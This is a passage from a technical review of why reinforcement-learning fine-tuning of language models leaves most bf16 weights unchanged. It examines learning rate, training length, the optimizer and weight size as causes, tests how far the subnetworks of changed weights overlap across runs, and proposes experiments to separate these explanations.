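The learning-rate limit varies, since Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO at 10⁻⁵ and above. It probably depends on the model, the batch size and the details of the algorithm. Practitioners may also choose a rate well below the limit, so a low rate in a published RL run doesn't prove that a higher one would have failed.

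The obvious control is to run SFT at RL's learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues did this in 2026, training Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with SFT on programming answers and with GRPO on programming problems. They used the runs to compare gradients but did not report how many weights SFT changed.

### Length of training

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that longer training has less and less effect, partly because the share of unchanged weights in the PRIME run seemed to settle near 80%. If weights moved in a random walk, this share would also fall more and more slowly, but it would never stop falling. Once it reached 80%, doubling the number of steps would lower it to about 73%, and reaching 50% would take more than nine times as many steps. On a plot of a single run, such a slow decline can easily look as if it has stopped.

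The PRIME checkpoints give more direct evidence that weights move back and forth during training. About 28% of the weights differed from their starting values at one or more checkpoints, but only 20% differed at the end, so about 8% changed and then returned. If every weight moved steadily in one direction, none would have returned.

If weights moved in a random walk, the number that ever crossed their rounding thresholds should be about 1.57 times the number that end up across. In units of the root-mean-square net movement, a random walk ends at an average distance of √(2/π), or 0.80, from its start, and the greatest distance it reaches averages √(π/2), or 1.25. When rounding thresholds are spread evenly near zero, the share of weights past their thresholds is proportional to the average distance, so the expected ratio is 1.25/0.80. Using only 21 evenly spaced checkpoints misses brief crossings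 and lowers the ratio to about 1.4, the same as in the PRIME run. The tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and any change in the learning rate would shift this prediction somewhat, but the number of returning weights is hard to reconcile with mostly steady movement.

Batch size offers another check on whether weights move randomly or steadily, because smaller batches mean more steps over the same data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their own DPO models from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with 32 examples per batch, and 63.3% of the weights stayed the same. In the released DPO model from the same checkpoint, 81.4% are unchanged. If its developers made one pass over the data with batches of 128, the size Mukherjee and colleagues used in another DPO run, the smaller batches gave four times as many steps. Random steps would then double the typical movement and lower the unchanged share from 81.4% to about 66%.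 Steps in a consistent direction would quadruple the movement and lower the share to about 44%. The measured 63.3% is much closer to the prediction for random steps, but smaller batches also make each gradient noisier, which favours random movement.

Longer RL runs change more weights. In Zhu and colleagues' own run on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of changed weights kept growing between 240 and 1,200 gradient updates. Among the public RL models trained from the same starting point, the two that used NVIDIA's ProRL method, which is designed for much longer training, have only 38.4% and 36.3% of their weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for the other three.

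The weights of these two models moved further than random steps of 10⁻⁶ would readily explain. A random walk would need about 26,000 optimizer updates to leave 36% of the weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report more than 3,000 training steps for ProRL, but a "step" in RL often means one batch of answers, which may be used for several optimizer updates. With four updates per batch, as in their own runs, 3,000 steps would be 12,000 updates, which would leave an estimated 48% of the weights unchanged. A higher learning rate could explain the remaining difference, as could a weak push in a constant direction that adds up over a long run. The published comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't list learning rates for the public models.

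DeepSeek-R1-Zero deviates in the other direction. Random steps of 10⁻⁶ would leave about 54% of the weights unchanged after 8,000 updates, but the survey reports 86.0%. R1-Zero may have used smaller steps, or its weights may be larger. Many changes may also have fallen below the absolute tolerance, and the survey's check with smaller tolerances does not include this model. Together, R1-Zero and the ProRL models show that the number of steps alone predicts very little about the unchanged share, and neither establishes a minimum for it.

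The learning-rate schedule can also produce a plateau. Gao and Gao point out that as the rate decays towards zero, the time a weight needs to reach its next rounding boundary grows without limit. The served copy then stops changing while the master weights are still moving. A flat curve at the end of such a run would reflect the schedule and be a poor measure of how much more the weights could change.

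### Training data and the training signal

If familiar training text keeps weights close to where they started, and Adam removes most of the effect of gradient size, the text must affect the weights mainly through the direction of the update steps. The steps would have to cancel out when the text is familiar and line up when it is unfamiliar.

Miahi and Belilovsky's staleness test does not address this. When the model trained on its own answers from up to 31 steps earlier, per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5%, and more than 97.5% of the weights matched even between checkpoints several steps apart.

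But stale text can still be familiar to the model. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, 31 steps move a weight by at most about 10⁻⁴ if no step is larger than the learning rate, and by much less if the steps cancel out. The model that wrote the answers was therefore almost identical to the one that learned from them. A demonstration by a person or a different model may contain wording that the trained model would almost never produce. Testing the effect of unfamiliarity would require training on such text with the same learning rate and number of steps.

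Per-step sparsity is also the wrong measure for this question. Once master weights have drifted to different positions between rounding boundaries, the chance that a step changes the stored value depends on the step's length and hardly at all on whether it goes in the same direction as the last one. Unfamiliar data could make Adam's steps longer, because a steady gradient gives a full-sized step, while a randomly fluctuating one gives a step about a quarter as long under the default settings. At most, this would raise the share of weights that change per step from about 1% to perhaps 4% or 5%. Over a whole run, however, whether the steps keep going in the same direction could determine whether most weights change or most stay the same.

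In the 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, the share of weights left unchanged at the end of training does not closely match how familiar the training text was to the model. DPO on the Tulu 3 8B SFT model left 63.3% of the weights unchanged with Tulu's own preference data and 85.4% with mathematics answers written by a different model, Eurus-2, although the Eurus-2 answers should have been less familiar. Starting from the Eurus-2 SFT model, DPO on stored answers left 87.1% unchanged, while PRIME, which trains on the model's own fresh answers, left 77.0%. The paper does not match the number of updates in either pair of runs, so a shorter run may explain the sparser result in each. The comparisons that favour familiar data have the same weakness.

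Shen and colleagues' on-policy distillation run is a more informative comparison because it uses the same learning rate and source of text as their RLVR run but a different training signal. Distillation ran for 299 steps and RLVR for 1,023, so if the steps were random, distillation would have left more weights unchanged, about 89% compared with 81%. Instead, distillation left 51.6% unchanged and RLVR left 77.2%.

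Distillation must therefore have moved weights much more consistently than RLVR, unless each of its reported steps contained many more optimizer updates. Distillation would need an average push of about a third of a full step to produce its measured result in 299 updates, while the RLVR result requires only about 2% of a full step. These figures depend on assumptions about weight sizes, but the ranking does not, because both runs started from the same weights.

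Weights probably move less in RL than in SFT because each answer gives the model less information. In distillation, a stronger model provides a target for every token. In RLVR, the whole answer gets one score, and subtracting the group's average makes some answers push up the same kinds of token that others push down. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly argue that an RL answer provides a roughly fixed number of bits of outside information, however long it is, while SFT gains information with every token. A weak signal spread over many tokens produces gradients that are mostly noise and update steps that mostly cancel out.

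Training on text from the model itself is not enough to keep most weights in place, because distillation also uses such text and does not have this effect. Such text may still help when the training signal is weak, as in rejection sampling, where the only information about which answers are right comes from the filter. An experiment would have to vary the text and the signal independently to separate their effects.

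The most direct measurement of consistency comes from the same 2026 paper, where gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. Both runs used Qwen3-1.7B, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 256, so the learning rate can't explain the difference. If the SFT figure held for each weight separately, SFT at this learning rate would move a weight of 0.025 past its threshold in just over 60 steps.

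However, the largest gradients have the most influence on cosine similarity over a whole model. A small group of weights with very large and steady gradients can bring the similarity close to 1 even when the gradients of most other weights are noise. This could happen in SFT, where Mukherjee and colleagues found that the standard deviation of typical gradient sizes across weights was about 22 times as large as in RL. Adam gives weights with small gradients steps similar in length to those of weights with large gradients, so sparsity depends on how consistent each weight's own gradient is. The figures also come only from step 50 of one SFT run and one RL run, and cover 430 million of the model's weights. They support the idea that RL's steps cancel more than SFT's, but they do not measure how much more for a typical weight.

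### Plain SGD

Changing the optimizer affects how many weights change more than any other intervention in this literature. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee et al., ICML 2026) reports that plain SGD can train a model by RL while changing fewer than 0.02% of its weights. The paper's GRPO experiments on mathematics also test two optimizers that each keep one of Adam's components. RMSProp rescales the step for each weight but does not average gradients. SGD with momentum averages gradients but applies the same learning rate to every weight.

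| Optimizer | Separate scaling for each weight | Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | Qwen3-8B, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 91.09% | 91.30% |
| RMSProp | Yes | 86.43% | 86.47% |
| SGD | No | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| SGD with momentum | No | 99.94% | 99.99% |

Scaling each weight's update separately accounts for the gap, and averaging gradients makes little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam enlarges updates to weights with small gradients, which would otherwise be lost to rounding. The smaller difference between RMSProp and AdamW is harder to interpret, because they tried RMSProp at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and kept the run with the best scores, without stating which rate that run used.

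SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW in the 500-step runs on synthetic puzzles and in PPO, where SGD left at least 99.9% of the policy's weights unchanged and AdamW about 88–89%. Most of these results show a smaller difference than the abstract's claim that SGD changes over 1,000 times fewer weights than AdamW. The GRPO figures imply ratios from about 80 to 870.

The models trained with SGD scored about as well as those trained with AdamW. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six benchmarks after SGD and 69.5% after AdamW, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.8% after SGD and 58.2% after AdamW. Differences this small mean little, since the six benchmarks include two AIME sets on which a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The results tables omit the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much training with either optimizer improved scores.

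The rounding account predicts very sparse updates with SGD because its steps are much smaller than AdamW's. SGD moves a weight by its gradient times the learning rate, which was 0.1 in almost all the runs. AdamW's learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, but AdamW also divides by the typical size of each weight's gradient. In a GRPO run on programming problems, Mukherjee and colleagues found that this division gave most weights an effective rate between 1 and 10. SGD at 0.1 therefore moves a typical weight 10 to 100 times less than AdamW does, or about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per step.

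Under SGD, even if all 270 steps went in the same direction, a typical weight would move by no more than about 2.7×10⁻⁵, less than half the change needed to alter the stored value of a weight of 0.025. Most stored values therefore can't change during the run, except those of very small weights and weights with unusually large gradients. Small gradients are enough to explain sparse updates under SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues gave this explanation for RL in general in 2025, but AdamW largely cancels the effect of gradient size.

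The absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ probably makes the SGD results look sparser than they are, because it excludes small changes in the smallest weights, which SGD's tiny steps can change most easily. With random steps of the sizes above, between 0.1% and 1% of all stored values would change over 270 steps, nearly all by less than the tolerance. The share of weights whose bits changed could therefore be 10 to 100 times the reported 0.01%. An exact comparison of the same checkpoints would show the true share.

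The low rank of SGD's updates can also be explained mostly by how few entries they change. Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many singular values account for 99% of the squared length of each matrix's change. In Qwen3-8B, the average was 26% of the maximum for SGD and 88% for AdamW. If 0.01% of the entries change in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 1,700 entries, so the rank of the change cannot exceed 41% of the maximum, wherever those entries are.

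Raising the learning rate would be a useful test of whether sparsity depends on step size. On Qwen3-8B, SGD reached similar rewards at rates of 0.1 and 1, learned less at 0.01 and collapsed at 10. For the same gradient, each step at a rate of 1 is ten times as long as at 0.1, so many more weights should cross their thresholds. If more weights change but the reward stays the same, the number of changed weights depends on the step size and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. The paper reports the rewards for this comparison but not the sparsity.

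### An experiment to separate the causes

The missing experiment would train several copies of one model with the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of updates. One copy would use GRPO, one SFT on demonstrations from another source, one SFT on its own correct answers, and one on-policy distillation. A suitable setting is AdamW at a constant 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 updates, with 32-bit master weights and an exact comparison of the bf16 values at the end. Repeating the runs at a higher learning rate, if GRPO stays stable, would show how the effects of learning rate and method compare.

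If SFT on demonstrations also left about 80% of the weights unchanged at 10⁻⁶, the learning rate and length of training would explain most of the published difference between RL and SFT. If SFT on demonstrations changed nearly all the weights while SFT on the model's own answers changed few, the familiarity of the text would explain the difference better. If distillation again changed many more weights than GRPO, the strength of the training signal would matter even when the text comes from the model itself.

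The trainer should also record, for each weight, the net movement of the master copy and the total distance it moved. The ratio of net movement to total distance is close to 1 when the steps go in the same direction and close to 0 when they cancel, so it measures how consistent the steps are without any rounding. Dividing the net movement by the weight's threshold would show how much of the sparsity comes from cancelling steps and how much from small ones.

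A first answer may not require new training. Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and examined the gradients at step 50. By then, full-sized steps in a consistent direction would have changed about 37% of the stored weights, while steps in random directions would have changed about 4%. If the team saved the weights from that step, comparing those weights with the starting checkpoint would distinguish the two cases.

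## Whether the same weights change across seeds, datasets and algorithms

Shiromani twice repeated the DPO stage of the released 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, with the training examples in different orders. The repeats left 47.8% and 47.9% of the bf16 weights unchanged, compared with 47.9% in the released model. This shows that the fraction of weights that change is reproducible, but not whether the same weights change each time.

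Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. both found that separate runs from the same starting model share more changed weights than expected by chance. Mukherjee et al. infer that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable subnetwork, and Zhu et al. infer that its geometry steers the updates. But small weights cross their rounding thresholds more easily in every run, which would also produce overlap.

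### Two measures of overlap

Let *A* and *B* be the subnetworks of two runs, containing shares *p* and *q* of the model's weights. The one-sided overlap of *A* is the fraction of its weights that also changed in the other run:

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|, which is *q* by chance.

If *B* were a random 20% of all weights, it would contain about 20% of *A*, regardless of the size of *A*. The one-sided overlap of *B* is the same intersection divided by |*B*|, and its chance level is *p*.

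Jaccard overlap divides the intersection by all the weights that changed in at least one run:

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, which is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*) by chance.

One-sided overlap and Jaccard overlap are both hard to interpret without knowing the level expected by chance. Two random subnetworks that each contain 30% of the weights have a one-sided overlap of 30% and a Jaccard overlap of 0.18. If each contains 90% of the weights, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance rises to 0.82.

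### Changing the seed, the data and the algorithm

Mukherjee and colleagues made three comparisons of which weights changed. The first two used DPO on the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, one varying the random seed and the other the data. The two datasets were Tulu's own preference pairs and a set that paired correct mathematics answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. The third compared a DPO run with the released PRIME model. Both were trained from the Eurus-2 SFT model, but the seed, data and algorithm all differed.

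| What differed | First subnetwork also in second | By chance | Second subnetwork also in first | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data (Tulu, then mathematics) | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlap as a percentage of each subnetwork differs when one run changes more weights than the other. Training on Tulu's data changed 36.7% of the weights, and training on the mathematics answers changed 14.6%. About 9.8% of the weights changed in both runs, which is 67.1% of the smaller subnetwork but only 26.7% of the larger one. Even if the larger subnetwork had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 40% of the larger subnetwork.

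The two DPO runs in the seed comparison differed mainly in the order of the examples, because the answers are stored and the starting weights are fixed. Yet about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. If training always found the same subnetwork, the overlap would be much higher. In on-policy RL, a new seed would also change the answers that the model learns from.

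Changing the data and algorithm as well as the seed did not clearly reduce the overlap. With only a new seed, the overlap was 38% of the way from the level expected by chance to the maximum that the two subnetworks' sizes allow. It was 48% of the way with new data, and 47% with a new seed, data and algorithm. The last comparison used a different starting model from the other two, so the ranking is uncertain, but these results suggest that much of the overlap comes from the starting weights rather than the training data. This is consistent with both steering by geometry and the effect of weight size.

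### Five RL runs from one model

Zhu and colleagues compared five public RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each matrix in the 13th transformer block, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets of weights that changed in every pair of models. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues' seed result is equivalent to a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance. The values in Zhu and colleagues' study are higher mostly because their runs changed more weights. Their chance levels imply that a typical run changed between 54% and 64% of the weights in each matrix, compared with 36.7% in the seed test. If the five runs had changed equal shares of the weights, their overlap would be between 30% and 37% of the way from chance to complete agreement, close to the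 38% for the seed test.

The five runs are less independent than Zhu and colleagues imply when they describe the data as disjoint. Four used GRPO, and the paper lists the same mixed data source for both NVIDIA models. The published overlap values also cover only one block.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a paper on combining RL training for several subjects, gives similar evidence from RLVR models trained on different subjects, starting from the same SFT model. The Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was well above the 0.18 baseline for random masks containing 30% of the weights. It stayed above chance when the tolerance for counting a weight as changed varied.

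### How weight size creates overlap

All these chance levels assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but small bf16 weights change more easily because their rounding thresholds are lower. Two runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights, so their subnetworks will overlap more than these levels predict, even if the runs are otherwise unrelated.

The effect is very large after a single step. In the bf16 run that Nazemi and colleagues measured, 0.58% of the weights changed in the first step, and only about 1% were small enough to change. If two runs with unrelated gradients each changed 0.58% of all weights, chosen at random from that same 1%, their one-sided overlap would be about 58%, compared with 0.58% if they were chosen at random from all the weights.

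Without 32-bit master weights, a weight's size determines throughout training whether it can change. Shiromani calculates that weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never change in this case. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, that was 90–91% of the weights at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶. Two such runs from the same starting model would make all their changes within the same tenth of the weights, even if everything else about them differed. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a study of partial fine-tuning, likewise uses only the weights' sizes before training to estimate the share that rounding freezes.

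Master weights weaken the effect because they let small updates accumulate, but a hypothetical case shows that moderate differences between weights are enough. Suppose a fifth of a model's weights each have a 90% chance of changing in a run, and the rest have a 23.4% chance. On average, 36.7% of the weights change, as in the seed test. The share that changes in both of two independent runs is

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.234² = 0.206.

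Dividing by 0.367 gives an overlap of 56%, compared with a uniform chance level of 36.7% and a measured overlap of 60.5%. In this example, a shared set of easily changed weights produces about four fifths of the measured excess over chance, even though the two runs are otherwise unconnected.

The numbers in that example are arbitrary, but the random-walk model used earlier for the share of unchanged weights, with its normally distributed weights and movements, gives a more realistic estimate. If the movements in two runs are unrelated and the runs leave shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the weights unchanged, the share unchanged in both is

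(2/π) · arcsin(sin(π*s*₁/2) · sin(π*s*₂/2)).

In the seed test, each run leaves 63.3% of the weights unchanged. The formula predicts that 49.6% stay unchanged in both runs, compared with 40.1% (0.633²) if every weight were equally likely to change. By the formula, about 23% of the weights should then change in both runs, which is 63% of those that change in each run. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a slightly lower overlap of 60.5%.

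Their absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ lowers the expected overlap, because the changes it misses are in the weights most likely to change in both runs. How much it lowers the overlap depends on how large the weights are. The following estimates account for the tolerance and assume median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018, the range Miahi and Belilovsky found in five other models.

| Comparison | Uniform chance | Estimate from weight size | Measured |
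|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 36.7% | 57–61% | 60.5% |
| New data, share of the Tulu subnetwork | 14.6% | 27–31% | 26.7% |
| New data, share of the mathematics subnetwork | 36.7% | 69–77% | 67.1% |
| All changed, share of the DPO subnetwork | 23.0% | 54–64% | 59.1% |
| All changed, share of the PRIME subnetwork | 12.9% | 30–36% | 33.2% |

Weight size can therefore explain nearly all the overlap in these comparisons. The overlap measured with new data is slightly below the estimates, and the overlap measured with a new seed is near the top of its estimated range. Runs on the same data may overlap slightly more than runs on different data, but the estimates are too rough to establish this.

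The five-run comparison gives almost the same result. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as changed if any of its bits differ, so the formula needs no correction for a tolerance.

| Matrix in the 13th block | Uniform chance | Estimate from weight size | Measured Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Attention key | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Attention value | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
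| Attention output | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MLP down | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MLP up | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MLP gate | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The MLP matrices process each position in the text separately. Weight size explains about 75% to 83% of the excess over chance, depending on the matrix. The remaining 0.02 to 0.04 could come from something else the runs share, or from errors in the assumptions. For example, the five runs changed different shares of their weights, which lowers the estimates by about 0.01. Differences in typical weight size between the rows of a matrix would raise them.

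These estimates also assume that all weights tend to move equally far, but in a real run some weights receive steadier gradients than others. If those weights differed between runs, the overlap would be lower than the estimate, and a preference shared by both runs could raise it back to the estimate. The close match therefore does not rule out steering by geometry, but it does show that an overlap well above uniform chance is not enough to establish it.

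The same problem affects *To Mix or To Merge*. If two runs each change 30% of the weights, counted bit by bit, the formula gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.44 from size alone. Exceeding the random baseline of 0.18 is therefore not evidence that RL on different subjects changes the same weights for any reason other than size.

### Rotating and permuting a layer

Zhu and colleagues tried to show that geometry plays a causal role by altering a model's weights without altering its output. They compared an ordinary RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base with a second ordinary run and with a run in which they had altered two layers this way before training. The overlap between the weights that changed in the ordinary run and those that changed in the altered run fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others.

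One modification was a rotation. Each attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, uses a value matrix to turn its input into a short list of numbers. An output matrix then reads that list. If an orthogonal matrix *R* rotates the list and the output matrix undoes the rotation, the layer's result stays the same:

(*VR*)(*W*ₒ*R*)ᵀ = *VRR*ᵀ*W*ₒᵀ = *VW*ₒᵀ,

because *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix. Here *V* contains the value vectors and *W*ₒ is the part of the output matrix that reads them. The other modification changed the order of the heads and rearranged all four attention matrices to match. Zhu and colleagues applied both modifications to layer 20 and only the rotation to layer 25.

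They conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the overlap, since disrupting it removed the overlap. However, the rotation also changes which entries are small, and they do not discuss this. Each new entry is a weighted sum of all the old entries in the same row of the head. With 128 numbers per head, the old entry at a given position contributes on average only 1/128 of the new entry's squared size. A weight near zero before the rotation is therefore no more likely than any other to be near zero afterwards. If rounding caused the overlap, the rotation would also reduce it to chance.

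The orthogonal rotation preserves every singular value of the value and output matrices, and the principal directions on the rotated side turn with the weights. The model's sensitivity to any given change also stays the same if the change is rotated with the weights. However, the rotation alters how this geometry lines up with individual entries. A geometric account can still predict a loss of overlap, because the entries that are large in the low-rank approximation change, but an account based on size alone also predicts this loss.

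Reordering the heads is even less informative. Adam updates each weight according to its own gradients, whatever its position in the matrix, so training a reordered model should produce the same changes at the new positions. Comparing the old positions with the new ones would show less overlap whether geometry, size or anything else determined which weights change.

Zhu and colleagues report in their main text that the overlap after the modification is at the random level, but in an appendix they say it is lower than random. This difference matters because scrambling weight sizes would reduce the overlap to the random level but not below it. They plot the result for each layer but don't give figures for how far the overlap is from the random level.

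A more useful version of the rotation experiment would keep the master weights from both runs, rotate the modified run's update back, and then compare it with the ordinary run's update. The comparison should use unrounded updates, because rounding the restored weights would bring back the original small entries and the overlap caused by their size.

### Stripes in the weight matrices

Zhu and colleagues also report where in a matrix the shared changes are, which a single overlap figure for the whole matrix can't show. For each weight in the 13th block, they calculated the fraction of the five RL runs that changed it. The weights that changed in most runs form stripes, which run along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. Each stripe corresponds to one internal channel of an attention head. RL checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and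 a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model show similar stripes.

The bands also persist as training goes on. In their own run from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of changed weights in each row of the query matrix and each column of the output matrix after 240, 720 and 1,200 gradient updates. The overall share rose, but the peaks and troughs stayed in the same places. The columns of the query matrix and the rows of the output matrix showed little pattern.

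The bands show that the shared changes are unevenly distributed, so uniform chance is the wrong baseline, but they do not show why some channels change more than others. Rounding alone will produce a band if the weights in one row are typically smaller than those in another. Under the random-walk estimate, when 60% of the weights in an average row change, 78% would change in a row with weights half the average size, and 47% in a row with weights one and a half times the average size. Differences this large would be easy to see on a map.

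Rounding would also keep the bands in place. As the weights move further from their starting values, every row gains changed weights, but rows with small weights still have the most. Some persistence would appear in any case, because all three measurements count changes from the same starting checkpoint, so a weight that has changed by update 240 will often still count as changed at update 1,200. A stricter test would count only the new changes between updates 240 and 720, and then between 720 and 1,200.

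The training signal could also produce bands. The gradient for one entry of a weight matrix is the input on its column times the error signal on its row, summed over tokens. A channel with a steady error signal can therefore push a whole row in consistent directions, and Adam would then move those weights further overall. Such bands would reflect how the network processes the training text and would appear in a rounded copy of the weights even if every weight had the same size.

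The Three-Gate Theory does not directly predict the bands, because the limits it places on updates apply to singular directions, which usually combine many rows and columns, and it does not derive a preference for particular attention channels. Zhu and colleagues show that in two models trained as agents, the bands of changed weights lie outside the bands of principal weights. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would also produce this pattern.

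The first check, which needs only the starting checkpoint, is to plot the typical weight size in each row of the query matrix beside the share of that row's weights that changed. If the two curves mirror each other, size explains the bands. If rows with equal typical weight sizes have very different shares of changed weights, something else about the channel matters.

The set of changed weights grows as training continues. *PRISM* (2026), a study of the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, tracked RL runs on two model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, from step 20 to step 960. Over that period, the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% rose from about 1.5% to between 5% and 6%. *PRISM* concludes that RL does not update a fixed subset of weights from the start.

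*PRISM* also found that, in every run, attention layers changed most, followed by MLP layers and then the Mamba layers that Nemotron-H uses alongside attention. This order among layer types would not by itself make two runs change the same weights within a matrix.

### A baseline matched for size

None of the overlap comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, or *To Mix or To Merge* uses a chance level that accounts for weight size. Researchers could calculate one without new training by grouping the starting weights by the powers of two they lie between, since weights in the same group have almost the same rounding threshold.

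Let *f_b* be the share of all weights in group *b*, and let *p_b* and *q_b* be the shares of that group that changed in each run. If the runs have nothing in common beyond the sizes of the starting weights, the share of weights that changes in both should be

Σ *f_b* · *p_b* · *q_b*.

Dividing by the total share that changed in one run gives the matched chance level for its one-sided overlap. The calculation should treat each matrix separately, because some layer types change more than others. It should also exclude the input embeddings of tokens that never occur in the training text. Those weights get no gradient, so without weight decay they stay unchanged in every run and make two subnetworks look more alike for a trivial reason.

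If the measured overlap equals the level expected from matching by size, weight size is enough to explain it, and the recurring subnetwork is largely a list of weights that easily round to a new value. A clearly higher overlap would mean that particular weights change repeatedly for some other reason. Matching by row and column as well as by size would then show whether the attention channels explain the excess or whether it extends to individual weights within a channel.

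The three OLMo-2 checkpoints with almost identical shares of unchanged weights would be good candidates for a first measurement of overlap. They came from one recipe, and Shiromani counted their unchanged weights by bitwise comparison. The expected overlap between any two of them is about 52% under uniform chance and 67% under the estimate from weight size. A measured overlap of 80%, for example, would be much stronger evidence of a recurring subnetwork than any of the published results. All three runs used the same preference data, so finding out whether the starting model was responsible would require a further comparison with different data.

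If training really does move small weights further, that difference would wrongly count as an effect of rounding in the size-matched baseline. Master weights record how far each weight moved before rounding, so the weights could be ranked by that distance and the top 10% compared across runs. This comparison needs no rounding threshold, and the expected overlap by chance is 10%.

A fixed threshold for movement could do the same job, but it has to suit the size of the updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. No weights moved that far in 200 steps of full fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model, and *What Broke & Why* concludes that there is no updated subnetwork at this threshold. The threshold was about a thousand times the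 typical movement implied by the reported norm of the update. A much lower one, applied to the master weights, would still be the same for large and small weights in a matrix and would leave enough changed weights to compare.

Another test is whether the weights that changed in both runs moved in the same direction. Rounding can hide a change, but it hides increases and decreases almost equally, so in two unrelated runs about half of these weights should have moved the same way. Much higher agreement between runs on different data would point to a shared cause other than weight size. One-sided and Jaccard overlap both ignore direction, because they count a weight as shared even if one run increased it and the other decreased it.

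Comparing runs trained with plain SGD would also help. *What Should We Freeze?* points out that weight size alone cannot predict which weights SGD leaves unchanged. The very sparse subnetworks that SGD produces should depend more on where gradients are large, so a high overlap between them would be harder to attribute to weight size.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the overlap to reduce compute, by finding a subnetwork with a less demanding method such as DPO and reusing part of it in a more demanding one such as PPO. They did not test this. In their own comparison, the DPO subnetwork contained only 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed. A model may still learn when PRIME updates only that subnetwork, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many independent random subsets of weights are sufficient for RLVR.

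## Whether the unchanged weights matter to what the model learns

The model uses all of its weights to produce every answer, including those that RL leaves unchanged. The dispute is about whether those weights have to change for the model to learn. When researchers freeze them, the model scores about as well as one trained without freezing. But when researchers let small updates reach the copy of the model that generates answers, the model often learns faster and occasionally learns worse. These results are compatible because the freezing experiments compare against ordinary RL runs, where rounding already keeps most small updates from reaching that copy.

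### Retraining only the subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way and built a mask *m*, with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for the rest. They then trained again from the same starting weights, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but multiplied each gradient by the mask so that only the weights that had changed in the first run could change. They did this once with DPO on a Tulu 3 8B model and once with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

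| Comparison of full and subnetwork-only training | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights equal in the two trained models, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Weights equal in the two trained models, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| Average score after full training | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Average score after subnetwork-only training | 41.9 | 72.2 |

They see this as a stronger result than the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin, which holds that a large network contains a small one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone. Here the small network also ends up with nearly the same weights as it would if the full network were trained.

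Much of that agreement is automatic, because full training left the weights outside the subnetwork at their starting values and the mask held them there. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the released Tulu 3 8B DPO model. If the DPO run in this experiment changed a similar share, the 6.0% of weights that differ make up about a third of the subnetwork. The same estimate for PRIME, based on the released PRIME model, is about two fifths. The paper doesn't include a second full run with the same settings, which would show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs.

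The 100% figure relies on a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is large compared with RL updates. Both runs used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, so a weight needs 200 full steps in one direction to move that far, or about 40,000 steps in random directions. Most weights never do, and a small weight can differ by several bf16 values and still count as matching. Weights above about 0.016 must match exactly, because neighbouring bf16 values there are more than 10⁻⁴ apart. It would be more useful to compare the untrained starting model with the fully trained one at the same tolerance. If they also match almost everywhere, the 100% figure is little evidence of what the second run learned.

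The gains in score are too small to show that freezing helps. On MATH-500, the test for PRIME, the 2.4-point gain is 12 problems out of 500, and the sampling error on each score is about two points. The largest gain for DPO, 3.5 points, is on a set of five-option LSAT questions, where the two models scored 21.3% and 24.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Mukherjee and colleagues also found a consistently lower training loss when they trained only the subnetwork, but they report no repeat runs. The results support the claim that subnetwork-only training works about as well as full training in these two settings.

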